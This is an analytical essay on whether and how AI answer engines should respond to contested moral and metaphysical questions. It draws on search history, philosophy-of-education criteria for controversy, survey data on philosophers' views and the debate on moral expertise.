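# Should answer engines answer contested moral and metaphysical questions, and how?

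## What is an answer engine, and how does it differ from a search engine?

An answer engine is a system that responds to a question by writing an answer, with or without links. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its ordinary search results. A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of pages that other people wrote, and the searcher opens some of them, compares them and comes to a conclusion. An answer engine does most of that reading and comparing itself and presents the result as a single answer.

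Answer engines have a very large audience. Adam Fry of OpenAI said in an interview that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, 2026). Fry also put ChatGPT's search-like queries at roughly a fifth of Google's volume. That comparison depends on OpenAI's own counting method, which includes every question that sends ChatGPT to the web. Southern notes in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (2026) that traffic data gives a different result.

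Someone who wants the melting point of gallium loses little by getting one answer instead of ten links. Other questions are harder to delegate to an answer engine. Whether abortion is wrong is a normative question, meaning one about what is right, good or ought to be done. Whether God exists and whether anyone has free will are metaphysical questions, meaning ones about what reality is fundamentally like that observation alone does not settle. All three are contested, which roughly means that informed people who reason carefully still disagree about them, though philosophers dispute the exact criterion. A single answer can hide the disagreement that a list of links would leave visible.

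### From ten links to one answer

The ranked list was never neutral either. In 2015 a creationist page was among Google's first results for "What happened to the dinosaurs?", well above the scientific explanations. Quartz's *Should search algorithms be moral?* attributed this to the page's headline, which differed from the query by one word, and to the many Americans who share the belief. Below the page were articles attacking the creationist account, followed by articles answering those attacks. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who sat on an advisory board for Google, thought the creationist view was insane but opposed removing the page because he did not want a private company to be in charge of what is true. That position is much harder for a company to maintain when it supplies the answer itself than when it only ranks other people's pages.

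Google had already started supplying answers by then. In 2012 it introduced the Knowledge Graph, a database that lets users read a fact on the results page without clicking a link. It draws on Wikipedia, the CIA World Factbook and licensed data such as sports scores and share prices. Johanna Wright, a Google product manager, described the company at the time as moving from an "information engine" to a "knowledge engine". *Easy Answers*, an essay in Real Life, cites a conjecture by the search consultant Pete Meyers that Google then turned to the open web for answers because no curated database could keep up with the nearly infinite number of questions people can ask.

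Google launched the featured snippet in January 2014. A featured snippet is a passage that Google's software copies from a web page and shows in a box above the links. According to Google's help page, automated systems choose the passage by how well it answers the request and how helpful it is to the user. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, defended direct answers as "quicker and less hassle than the ten blue links" (Search Engine Land, *The Growth Of Direct Answers*). Phones and voice assistants then gave Google a stronger reason to answer directly, because a small screen has little room for results and a voice assistant can hardly read ten of them aloud. In a January 2018 post, Google explained that the traditional list does not work as well in those settings.

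The boxes did well on plain facts. Google's post cites an outside test from 2017 that found 97.4 percent of snippets and similar formats accurate. Contested questions produced odder results. In 2014, a person who typed "Does God exist?" into DuckDuckGo, a smaller rival of Google, got a box with the opening of Wikipedia's article on the existence of God. Google showed no box, and its top link was an essay by a former atheist giving six reasons to say yes. The outcome depended on which page the software ranked highest, and neither company had set out to take a position on theism.

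Google also admits in its post that the searches "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" produced contradictory snippets. The software favoured pages that agreed with the wording of the question, so it matched people who asked whether reptiles were good pets with a page praising them. The same mechanism would be more serious for questions about abortion or religion, where it would return each questioner's own assumption as the answer.

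Google conceded that it had deserved criticism for a snippet to the effect that women are evil, and said it had not given enough weight to the authority of sources on rare and fringe queries. In June 2021, people who searched for the ugliest language in India got a box naming Kannada, which some 40 million people speak. The News Minute's *Google India apologises for Kannada being search result for ‘ugliest language’* reported that the sentence seemed to come from an obscure website with a name about debt consolidation. Politicians and activists protested, and Google apologised, adding that such results do not reflect its opinions. Better sourcing would not have fully solved this problem, because no language is the ugliest and the box had no way to show that the question rested on a false premise.

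Language models removed the last restriction. A language model is software that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, so it can write a passage that exists nowhere else. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (2023) explains that a retrieval system can return only documents already in its collection, whereas a generative model returns a response tailored to the request. Google demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but said it had no plans to put it into products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most search companies have since added composed answers of their own. Mojeek, a small search company, has refused. In *Mojeek is Not an Answer Engine*, written for the company, colin (2025) complains that such answers collapse many sources into one passage and turn exploration into passive consumption. Mojeek has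 a commercial interest in this view, but the description of what happens to the sources is fair.

### The dilemma of the direct answer

The German computer scientists Potthast, Hagen and Stein named the problem in *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2020), before ChatGPT existed. They argued that users plainly prefer direct answers, but that providing them has greater drawbacks than it first appears. In his contribution to *Conversational Search* (2020), a research seminar report, Potthast described the tradeoff as speed and convenience against the risk of error and "a reduced hypothesis space for decision making".

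Search results can add to a person's hypothesis space, the set of candidate answers they consider before settling on one. Suppose someone searches for whether eating meat is wrong and sees links to an animal charity, a farmers' association and a philosophy encyclopaedia. Even if they open only one, they can tell from the other titles that there is a dispute and roughly who the parties are. An answer engine that gives a single answer can leave out that information, and Potthast observes that voice-only systems usually give no hint that other answers exist.

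Better technology makes errors rarer, but it does not stop direct answers from narrowing people's view. Benno Stein told MIT Technology Review that even perfect technology would not give perfect answers, because the world is complex and people stop thinking about that when they see a direct answer. His co-author Matthias Hagen said that the answer to most questions is "It depends", which is hard to get across to someone who is searching. The information scientist Chirag Shah added that a single answer hides both the sources and any disagreement between them.

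Users seem at least partly aware of the trade-off they accept. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) followed 22 people through four tasks each, using web search and a chatbot. Participants said they knew they were risking misinformation and missing sources in exchange for less effort, and one preferred to stay with the chatbot because reading everything seemed too much. Checking did not noticeably help them. Across the 88 sessions, the correlation between using some method of verification and getting the right answer was 0.03. The sample is small, and the tasks had right answers, so careful checking could in principle catch a mistake. Someone checking a reply about the existence of God would find no source that settles the question.

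Language models ease the dilemma in one respect. They can compose a reply that sets out as many sides as their developer chooses, whereas a snippet from a single page could seldom present even two fairly. Stein suggested that engines give the pros and cons of different viewpoints, but he doubted that people would want them. He said that someone who never clicks through to the second page of results will not want to read different arguments either. The remaining dilemma is mostly about how much people are willing to read, and commercial pressure favours shorter replies.

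### How an engine produces a reply

Many engines now combine search with a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When a user types "Is it wrong to eat meat?", the system first searches for documents and then gives them to the model along with the question. Potthast (2026) explains in *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval* that this reduces the model's tendency to make things up. The model can also reply without searching, using what it learned in training.

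The engine begins with retrieval. It turns the question into one or more queries and looks them up in an index, which records the terms each stored page contains. Then it ranks the matches by estimated relevance. This ranking already involves a value judgment, because someone had to decide what relevance means. If it means similarity to the question's wording, a question about meat-eating that contains "wrong" will tend to bring up pages that call it wrong, as we would expect from the reptile searches.

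The engine then selects sources, passing only some of the matches to the language model. The usual remedy for bad matches is to prefer authoritative pages. This works for the date of a battle, but it is unclear who the authorities are on the ethics of eating meat. A moral philosopher, a bishop, a nutritionist and a livestock farmer all have some claim, and whoever ranks them takes a view on what kind of question it is. Potthast also reports an unintended bias in retrieval, where language models favour machine-written documents over authentic ones. As machine-written text spreads across the web, engines may increasingly draw on the output of other engines.

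The model then composes the reply by assigning a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the retrieved pages and on the text the model was trained on. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that text included 570 gigabytes of crawled web pages, 50 gigabytes of material from Reddit and 11 gigabytes from Wikipedia, according to Potthast (2023), in *Generative Search and Biases*. Composing a reply involves many small judgments, such as whether to write "animal agriculture" or "factory farming" and which side of a debate to put last. The reply may also give four sentences to the case against meat and only one to the case for it.

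Two further influences are in place before the user types anything. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from text, in which its makers shape how it replies. Potthast describes the recipe for InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on 13,000 prompts with answers that people had written by hand.
2. It took another 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine answers in order from best to worst, and trained a second model, the reward model, to score answers accordingly.
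3. It trained the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

These figures date from January 2022, and companies have since made the method much more elaborate, but they still show where values enter the process. Someone has to decide whether a cautious overview of the meat debate is better or worse than a frank opinion, and the model then applies that preference to questions whose answers no one ranked. That decision is probably the most consequential judgment in the process, and users don't see it.

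The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company or developer gives a model before the user's message. A company or developer can use it to instruct the model to withhold opinions on moral controversies, or to be brief, which on a contested question in effect means leaving positions out. Developers who build products on a model can add their own instructions, so the same model may answer questions about meat differently in a vegan cooking app than on a butcher's website. Some companies have published rules on such matters, and a few governments have begun to do so too.

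### The possible replies

The table lists six kinds of reply these choices can produce, with an invented example of each for the question about meat.

| Form of reply | What it does | "Is it wrong to eat meat?" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to address the substance of the question | "That is a personal decision, and I don't take part in moral debates. Would you like a recipe?" |
| Survey answer | Sets out the main positions without ranking them | "Some people think it wrong because animals suffer. Others think it acceptable if the animals lived well, or think that animals have no moral claim on us." |
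| Weighted survey | Also says how much support each position has, and among whom | "Most people eat meat and think it permissible. Objections are much more common among academic philosophers, though they disagree with one another too." |
| Conditional answer | Says what follows if one accepts certain premises | "If an animal's pain matters as much as similar human pain, then buying factory-farmed meat is wrong for anyone who can easily eat something else." |
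| Verdict with reasons | Says which position is correct or more plausible, and why | "Usually, yes. Factory farming causes severe suffering, and most people in rich countries can eat well without it." |
| Bare verdict | Says which position is correct or more plausible, and stops | "No, there is nothing wrong with it." |

Real replies often mix these forms, for instance by surveying the positions and then leaning towards one in the last sentence. Even the more reticent forms involve commitments. The refusal above calls eating meat a personal decision, which someone who thinks it gravely wrong would deny. The survey mentions neither the climate nor any religious rule about food, so writing it involved deciding which positions were the main ones. With the conditional answer, the reader's impression depends on which premise the engine chooses to spell out. Had it begun with "If animals have no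 moral standing", an equally valid inference would have left the opposite impression.

The same forms of answer work for metaphysical questions, with some differences. An engine that gives a weighted survey of opinion on the existence of God has to specify whose opinion it is weighing, because most people believe in a god and most academic philosophers do not. A conditional answer suits the question of free will especially well, because much of the dispute is about what the term means. An engine could reply that if free will requires the ability to have acted otherwise given exactly the same past and laws of nature, and if that past and those laws determine everything that happens, then nobody has free will. Philosophers who believe in free will can accept this statement and reject one of its two conditions.

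## What makes a question contested rather than factual?

An answer engine that answered questions of fact and left questions of value to the user would handle many queries badly. Whether slavery was wrong is a question of value, but hardly anyone would want to be told that opinions differ, and creationists still dispute the age of the Earth, which is a question of fact. Some philosophers therefore hold, as Tillson reports in *When to Teach for Belief* (2017), that schools should teach whatever the sciences have shown and, on moral and political questions, whatever the community agrees on, such as that slavery is wrong or that women deserve the vote. This standard gives the right results today, but it would have given the wrong ones in communities that agreed slavery was fine, which is a reason to doubt that agreement settles moral questions.

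The rule also assumes that there are no moral facts. Moral realists think that there are, and that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) found that 62.1 percent of academic philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26.1 percent towards its denial. An engine that introduces every moral question with "this is a matter of values, not facts" therefore takes the minority side in a philosophical dispute, though probably nobody at the company intended this.

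Many questions are partly factual and partly contested. Whether a country should keep the death penalty depends partly on whether executions deter murder, an empirical question that is hard to answer because nobody can observe the same country in the same year both with and without executions. It also depends on whether the state may kill someone as a punishment, and we can't answer that with crime statistics. Someone who thinks murderers deserve to die may support executions whether or not they deter, and someone who thinks the state must never kill a prisoner will oppose them either way. An answer engine can report the evidence on deterrence and address the justice of the penalty separately. But some questions are harder to separate. In "Does the death penalty work?", "work" could mean deterring murder, delivering retribution or comforting victims' families, and the engine has to choose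 which to address.

Abortion also raises a metaphysical question. Embryologists can describe how a fetus develops week by week, but they cannot determine from this alone at what point there is a person, because that depends on what a person is. Answering the metaphysical question would not settle the moral one either, since some philosophers argue that a woman may end a pregnancy even if the fetus is a person.

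Metaphysical questions fit the fact–value distinction worst. They concern what is the case, since God either exists or does not, whatever anyone values, but there is no agreed method for finding out. Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers which methods were the most useful or important in their field. Just under half (49.5 percent) chose intuition-based philosophy, which tests theories against what seems true about particular cases, and 29.0 percent rejected it. More philosophers rejected experimental philosophy, which borrows the methods of psychology, than chose it (35.9 percent to 32.6 percent). Philosophers do not seem to move much closer to agreement over time either. Among people who answered both this survey and its 2009 predecessor, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points.

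### Three criteria from the classroom

Philosophers of education have argued for decades about which questions are open, because teachers have to decide which ones to treat that way. They distinguish directive teaching, which aims to persuade students that a claim is true or false, from nondirective teaching, which aims at understanding and deliberately leaves the conclusion to the student. Answer engines face a similar choice between giving a verdict and surveying the different views. The analogy is imperfect, because a teacher knows the students and can return to the subject later, whereas an engine often replies once, to a stranger. Still, the debate has produced three criteria that are more exact than "fact versus value".

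The behavioural criterion counts a question as contested if people disagree about it. Robert Dearden, a British philosopher of education, rejected this criterion in 1981. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) sets out his two objections. The first is that children argue about capital cities and spelling, which have well-established answers. The second, more serious objection is that the criterion encourages people to confuse what is true with what some group regards as true, which Dearden thought would lead to a "sociological carnival". Michael Hand, who took up Dearden's work in 2008, found the first objection weak, since a playground dispute over capital cities is a real dispute for the children in it. He rejected the criterion on the grounds that even a real dispute doesn't show that a teacher should leave the matter open.

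The behavioural criterion counts too many questions as contested, including whether the Earth is round, which some people deny. It also misses some. Hand pointed out that many questions without a settled answer are too remote from people's concerns to cause a dispute. For example, philosophers disagree about whether a statue and the lump of clay it is made from are one thing or two. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 30.1 percent said one and 41.8 percent said two, but the public doesn't argue about it. The criterion would also leave an answer engine open to manipulation, since an oil company could make climate science count as contested by paying enough people to deny it.

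By the epistemic criterion, in Dearden's formulation, a question is contested when "contrary views can be held without those views being contrary to reason". Hand defends this criterion by arguing that education should above all equip students to think and act rationally. In his view, teachers should therefore show students the evidence for a claim and encourage them to accept it if, and only if, the evidence is good enough. Hand concludes that teachers should leave open exactly those questions on which the evidence and arguments permit more than one answer.

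That argument doesn't automatically apply to answer engines, because there is no agreement that their purpose is to make users more rational. Tillson's version applies more easily. He thinks Hand's main arguments fail, but defends the criterion for "momentous" propositions, meaning those on which a false belief does serious harm. In such cases, he argues, letting students go on believing something false would be immoral as well as bad teaching. The moral reason would apply equally to an engine whose user asks whether a dangerous cure works. Tillson also states the test in terms of knowledge, saying that teachers should teach as true what is known to be true, and present as possible what is unknown but still a live option. This differs slightly from Dearden's test, since a person can reasonably doubt something that others know.

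Hand applied the criterion to a disputed moral question in *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* (2007). Many people think homosexual acts are wrong, so on the behavioural criterion the question is open. According to *Reading Task* (Aldridge, 2026), a study guide to the article, Hand reached the opposite result after examining three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong and finding none of them rationally defensible. He concluded that teachers should encourage students to believe that such acts are morally acceptable. Aldridge calls this a bold move and refers students who want to resist it to a well-known opposing argument by the legal philosopher John Finnis.

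Applying the epistemic test requires assessing the arguments themselves, and people who do this reach different results. A philosophy teacher who posted *Should teachers of controversial issues disclose their opinions* (2014) on the blog Crooked Timber teaches only issues with powerful arguments on more than one side, and therefore leaves out same-sex marriage and gun rights. Anders and Shudak also look for reasonable disagreement, but they say both issues pass the test, along with abortion, because people have reasoned their way to contrary positions on them and courts have weighed the evidence.

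A deeper difficulty is whether reasonable disagreement of the required kind is possible at all. Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 70.2 percent said yes while 19.4 percent said no. If the minority is right, any body of evidence supports exactly one response, so contrary views can both be reasonable only if the people who hold them have different evidence. A good answer engine might give all its users much the same evidence. The only questions still contested for them would then be those on which the only rational response is to suspend judgment.

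Under the political criterion, a moral question is contested when the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and liberties, do not imply an answer to it. Racial discrimination would be a settled question, because it violates equal citizenship, while the ethics of premarital sex would be open. This criterion is attractive to a company because it lets the company point to widely accepted constitutional principles instead of assessing the arguments itself.

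Hand's main objection to the political criterion is that the line between public and private values limits what the state may force people to do, whereas directive teaching is a way of giving advice. Schools rightly encourage pupils to eat well and exercise, though it would be wrong for the state to compel them. An answer engine doesn't compel anyone either, so the objection also applies to using the criterion for engines. Hand adds that promoting whatever moral outlook society happens to favour is "scarcely philosophically respectable". Anders and Shudak illustrate this with divorce, which people once condemned as a threat to the family and therefore to the state, then argued about, and now mostly accept as a free choice between adults. On the political criterion, the question was settled, became open and was then settled the other way, even if no one had found a better argument.

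Petrovic (2013), in *Reason, Liberalism, and Democratic Education*, defends the criterion by replying that what strikes people as reasonable is partly a product of social habit. Someone brought up to regard heterosexuality as the only normal condition may find bad arguments against homosexuality persuasive, and Petrovic looks to the public values of liberal democracy as a corrective. This is a serious worry about the epistemic criterion, since upbringing also shapes the people who apply it. But some liberal philosophers would let schools teach only what politically reasonable citizens could accept, and Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that this view either has absurd consequences or undermines itself in trying to avoid them. An answer engine also operates in many countries, some of which are not liberal democracies, and the public-values criterion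 does not tell it whose values to use.

None of these criteria explains why some disputes last so long. The philosopher W. B. Gallie offered a partial explanation in 1956 with the idea of an essentially contested concept. His examples included art, democracy and social justice. People value each of these, but they can weigh its components differently, so they keep arguing about how to use the concept properly even when they agree about the facts. Gallie did not think every use was equally good. His account fits the question of whether the death penalty is just, because the answer depends largely on what justice requires. It helps less with the existence of God, because two people can mean the same thing by "God" and still disagree about whether God exists.

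### What philosophers believe

Anders and Shudak find all three criteria insufficient and propose that a question is controversial if authoritative experts in the relevant fields cannot agree on it. For moral and metaphysical questions, the obvious experts are academic philosophers, and Bourget and Chalmers provide the best data on their views. In October and November 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. They invited regular faculty in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. The figures below are percentages of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each view. Some rows add up to slightly more than 100 because respondents could endorse several answers.

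| Question | Answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| God | Atheism 66.9; theism 18.9; other 14.0 |
| Free will | Compatibilism (we have free will even if earlier causes determine everything) 59.2; libertarianism (we have free will, and it requires that they do not) 18.8; no free will 11.2; other 11.4 |
| Moral realism | Realism 62.1; anti-realism 26.1; other 11.8 |
| Eating animals, in ordinary circumstances | Eating meat is permissible 48.0; only other animal products are 26.5; neither is 18.4; other 9.9 |
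| Abortion in the first three months, with no special circumstances | Permissible 81.7; impermissible 13.1; other 5.4 |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75.1; permissible 17.7; other 7.1 |

Philosophers disagree much more about some moral questions than others. They are almost evenly divided over eating meat, but more than four in five think that early abortion is permissible. Their near-agreement on abortion does not settle the question on the epistemic criterion, because the 13 percent who disagree might have a defensible argument. It does not settle the question on the behavioural criterion either, because the public disagrees bitterly. The survey measures the distribution of opinion in one profession, and we cannot determine from any survey how lopsided that distribution must be before a question counts as settled.

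The answers are also connected. The correlation between believing in God and thinking abortion permissible was −0.65, which is very strong for survey data. (A correlation of −1 would mean that belief in God perfectly predicted thinking abortion impermissible, and vice versa.) So part of the agreement on abortion probably reflects the small number of theists in philosophy departments. An engine that reported the abortion figure as the independent finding of moral experts would omit the important fact that these experts' views about God strongly predict their views on abortion.

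Who counts as an expert matters even more for the question of God. Among respondents who chose a side, 77.8 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorsed theism, compared with 17.0 percent of everyone else. These figures exclude "other" answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the 18.9 percent in the table; calculated the same way, the share of theists in the whole sample is about 22 percent. An engine could truthfully report that most experts believe in God or that most do not, depending on whom it consults. Similarly, 73.7 percent of the specialists and 12.5 percent of the others said design explains why the constants of physics seem so well suited to life.

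Specialists in the philosophy of religion may hold the views they do because they know the arguments better and the arguments are good, or because religious people are more likely to enter the field. Bourget and Chalmers point out that their data do not show which way the influence runs. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, reports that critics regard the field as thinly veiled apologetics, in which philosophers accept the conclusions in advance and then look for arguments. The arguments could be sound even if the critics are right about many individuals. But the dispute means that deferring to the specialists is not a neutral choice, and neither is deferring to the profession as a whole, most of whose members work on something else.

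The effect is smaller in ethics. Among those who picked one of the listed positions, 40.6 percent of specialists in applied ethics thought it permissible to eat meat, compared with 55.1 percent of other philosophers. Four out of five of the survey's respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking departments, and more than half worked in the United States. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that they included no questions from non-Western traditions. A survey of theologians, or of philosophers at Indian or Iranian universities, might produce quite different results.

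### Eight queries, sorted three ways

The next table applies the three criteria to eight questions a user might ask. "Open" means that the question counts as contested. Philosophers devised the political criterion for moral questions, but the table also applies it to the others as an experiment. Several entries are debatable.

| Query | Behavioural: do people disagree? | Epistemic: can they reasonably disagree? | Political: do public values leave it open? |
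|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | Open, because a few people think so | Settled | Open, absurdly |
| Was slavery wrong? | Settled, or very nearly | Settled | Settled by equal liberty |
| Are homosexual acts wrong? | Open | Settled according to Hand, open according to his critics | Disputed: public values protect the freedom, but perhaps not the moral claim |
| Is abortion wrong? | Open | Open | Depends on the country |
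| Does the death penalty deter murder? | Open | Open until the evidence is good enough | Open, but for the wrong reason |
| Is the death penalty just? | Open | Open | Depends on the country |
| Does God exist? | Open | Open on most views | Open, because a liberal state takes no side |
| Are a statue and its clay one thing? | Settled by default, since few people have considered it | Open | Open |

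The political criterion cannot work alone because it doesn't settle factual questions. No constitutional value implies that the Earth is round, so under this criterion the Earth's shape is an open question. So is whether the death penalty deters crime, although the constitution is irrelevant there and an engine ought to look at the research. A company that used the political criterion would need a different one for facts. It would then have to separate the factual from the moral in every mixed question, and would face the same difficulties that the death penalty raises.

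The three criteria agree on slavery only because we are applying them today. If an answer engine had existed in the United States in 1850, the behavioural criterion would have classed slavery as an open question, because people disagreed about it. An engine that took its public values from the law would have had trouble condemning slavery, because the law protected it in much of the country. Only the epistemic criterion would have let the engine reply that the defenders of slavery were wrong and their arguments bad. Yet many educated people of the time found those arguments respectable, and the company's staff might have been among them. The epistemic criterion gives the right answer if the people applying it reason well, and good reasoning about slavery was scarce in 1850.

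Homosexuality is the hardest row because the criteria lead to different answers to a question people do ask. A company that followed the behavioural criterion would survey the competing views, while one that followed Hand's reasoning would give a verdict. One that followed the political criterion would separate the legal right from the moral question, which would satisfy neither those who want the acts condemned nor those who want them accepted. The epistemic criterion seems the most defensible of the three because only it depends on whether there is any case for a view, but it also gives the most discretion to whoever applies it.

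### Who decides what is settled?

That discretion creates another problem, because people disagree about which questions are open as well as about the answers. Classifying a question therefore sometimes means taking a side. Sokal (2026), in *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to “Disciplinary Competence”*, discusses a current example. Some scholars in fields such as philosophy and gender studies think that whether trans women are women is a central question for feminism. Others in the same fields, with similar credentials, insist that it has been settled and is no longer reasonably open to inquiry. An engine that surveys the positions treats the question as open, which the second group rejects, while one that gives a verdict treats it as settled, which the first group rejects even if many of them agree with the verdict.

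Sokal argues that when a profession stops discussing a view, we can conclude little until we know why it stopped. Western biology departments do not usually invite creationists to give seminars. Soviet biology departments around 1950 did not usually invite geneticists, because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's rejection of Mendelian genetics was the official party line. The two cases look alike from the outside, but Western biologists reached their position through two centuries of free debate, while the Soviet party imposed its own. An engine's developers could usefully ask of any apparent consensus whether dissenters were free to challenge it. This test will not resolve the hard cases, though, because people on the losing side of an argument often believe that the debate was not free. Sokal himself makes that charge about gender, and the scholars he criticises would reject it.

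Treating every disputed question as open has drawbacks too, though it may seem safer. In Tes' *Some topics are not open to debate*, Hand complains of classroom materials that encourage teachers to give equal weight to conflicting views on everything, even bullying. An even-handed survey of whether homosexual acts are wrong likewise implies to a gay teenager that condemning them is reasonable. That is a claim about the quality of the arguments, and while it may be true, Hand would say it is false.

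The problem is the same in metaphysics. Even the modest-sounding claim that God's existence is an open question conflicts with the position of the Catholic Church, which has taught since 1870 that human reason can know with certainty that God exists. Some atheists are equally confident that science leaves no role for God. Both would say that "reasonable people disagree" misjudges the evidence. An engine can report their objections, but it still has to decide whose objections are worth reporting, and it would presumably not report those of people who think the Earth is flat.

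Companies can at least consider which mistake is easier to correct. If an engine treats a settled question as open, users still see the better view alongside the worse one, though some will choose the worse. When it treats an open question as settled, the reply omits the arguments that might have exposed the error. This is a reason to require stronger support for calling a question settled than for calling it open. The reason is weaker where a false belief could do serious harm before anyone corrects it, as with a bogus cure, and people will disagree about which moral errors are harmful in that way.

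## Can an answer engine know the answer?

Suppose a company has decided that the ethics of eating meat is an open question. Its engine could still give a verdict, just as a philosopher who thinks the question open may have a view on it. One reason to hold back is that the engine may not be competent to judge. The argument from incompetence goes like this:

1. An answer engine should give a verdict only where it is reliable.
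2. Nobody can establish that an engine is reliable on contested questions.
3. Therefore, an engine should not give verdicts on contested questions.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because an engine might be reliable without anyone being able to show it, and its verdicts would then satisfy the first premise. For the conclusion to follow, the first premise has to be that an engine should give a verdict only where someone can show that it is reliable.

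This stricter rule is more plausible for bare verdicts than for verdicts with reasons. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that developers can test a cancer detection system for safety and reduce its risks, and asks how anyone could do the same for a chatbot that serves as partner, therapist and adviser. No hospital should use a detector with an unknown error rate, but we don't apply the rule to people who give moral advice. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a weekly column in the New York Times Magazine, and nobody has measured how often he is right. This seems acceptable because he gives reasons, and readers who find them weak can ignore his conclusion.

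### The missing independent check

The philosopher Sarah McGrath's work supports the claim that nobody can establish an engine's reliability. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) reports her argument that ethics has no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", to show who is getting things right. Even people who distrust weather forecasters can check a prediction of rain by looking out of the window. To check an adviser's verdicts on abortion, we would need a list of correct verdicts, and whoever wrote it would have to take a side. McGrath adds that philosophers have studied such questions thoroughly without reaching agreement. She allows that some people may be much better than others at answering moral questions, but argues that we can't identify them, even if we are among them.

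Mathematics is different because a computer program can check every step of a proof against fixed rules of inference. AI systems now write proofs of difficult theorems, and the program checks these the same way as any other proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system or understand how it found the argument. People still have to accept the axioms and confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, but mathematicians can usually agree on both.

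A program could check some moral arguments in the same way. It could confirm that if it is wrong to cause severe suffering for the sake of a pleasant meal, and buying factory-farmed meat does that, then buying it is wrong. It could not confirm the moral premise, which is what people disagree about. The same is true in metaphysics. In 2013 two computer scientists used software to verify a version of Kurt Gödel's proof that God exists. The conclusion follows from the axioms, which atheists reject. Computer checking can therefore support a conditional answer, but it cannot settle the question.

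We can't settle whether an engine's moral verdicts are right by comparing them with those of an acknowledged expert. The philosopher Cholbi argues that what makes someone a moral expert depends on which moral theory is true. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much well-being they produce, might look for someone good at predicting consequences. A Kantian might care more about whether the expert can tell when one person is treating another merely as a means.

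Even without a check on who is right, we can still find out that someone is probably wrong. Nathan King objected in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* (2011) that McGrath had given her key premise too little support. McGrath later accepted his example of the abolitionists, who had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' judgment. Sherman notes that no independent check shows that financial interests distort moral views in particular, but they distort other views, so it is reasonable to expect them to distort moral views too. Misinformation is a similar warning sign, since many defenders of slavery held false beliefs about race. The point about financial interests also applies to answer engines. A company that sells one has a financial interest in not driving customers away, so there is reason to be suspicious if its engine gives the moral answers that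 offend the fewest customers.

### What there is to know

The argument from incompetence assumes that a moral verdict can be correct. Whether it can is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

If moral realism is true, an engine could in principle know that eating meat is wrong, but it could also be mistaken for decades without anyone finding out, so the lack of a check on its answers is most worrying for realists. Realism also suggests that there should be moral experts, since some people are presumably better than others at discovering facts that aren't obvious. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath argues that this is a problem for realists, because relying on a moral expert seems odd in a way that relying on a geographer does not. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*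 extends the puzzle to any view on which the answer to a moral question does not depend on whom you ask. One such view is Christine Korsgaard's, which derives moral requirements from what it takes to be an agent and has much the same consequences for an engine as realism.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a culture or a person. On this view, "Is it wrong to eat meat?" has no answer until someone specifies whose standards apply, and an engine that just says "yes" has left that out. But relativism makes competence easier to test, because researchers can find out what a group's standards are and compare the engine's answers with them. Early models did poorly on a task of this kind. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two older OpenAI models' predictions with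 the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good actions higher, and bad actions lower, than people did.

Expressivists think that moral sentences express attitudes such as disapproval and do not describe facts. On the simplest version of this view, an engine that calls meat-eating wrong has no moral fact to get right. It is also unclear whose disapproval the sentence expresses, since a language model may not have attitudes and may only reproduce those of the people who trained it. More sophisticated expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, allow that attitudes can be better or worse, for example because they rest on false information or conflict with a person's other commitments. On their view, an engine could be competent at moral questions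 by being well informed and coherent.

Some failings count against an engine on nearly all of these views, so we can identify them without settling metaethics. Two examples are getting the facts about slaughterhouses wrong and giving opposite verdicts on the same case because someone changed the wording.

### When equally informed people disagree

Persistent disagreement threatens human confidence as much as an engine's. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Conciliationists believe peers should become less confident when they discover they disagree. If one is 80 percent sure that eating meat is wrong and the other is 20 percent sure, splitting the difference would leave both at 50 percent. Some conciliationists, including McGrath, recommend suspending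 judgment instead. Defenders of the steadfast view think a person can reasonably keep their original opinion.

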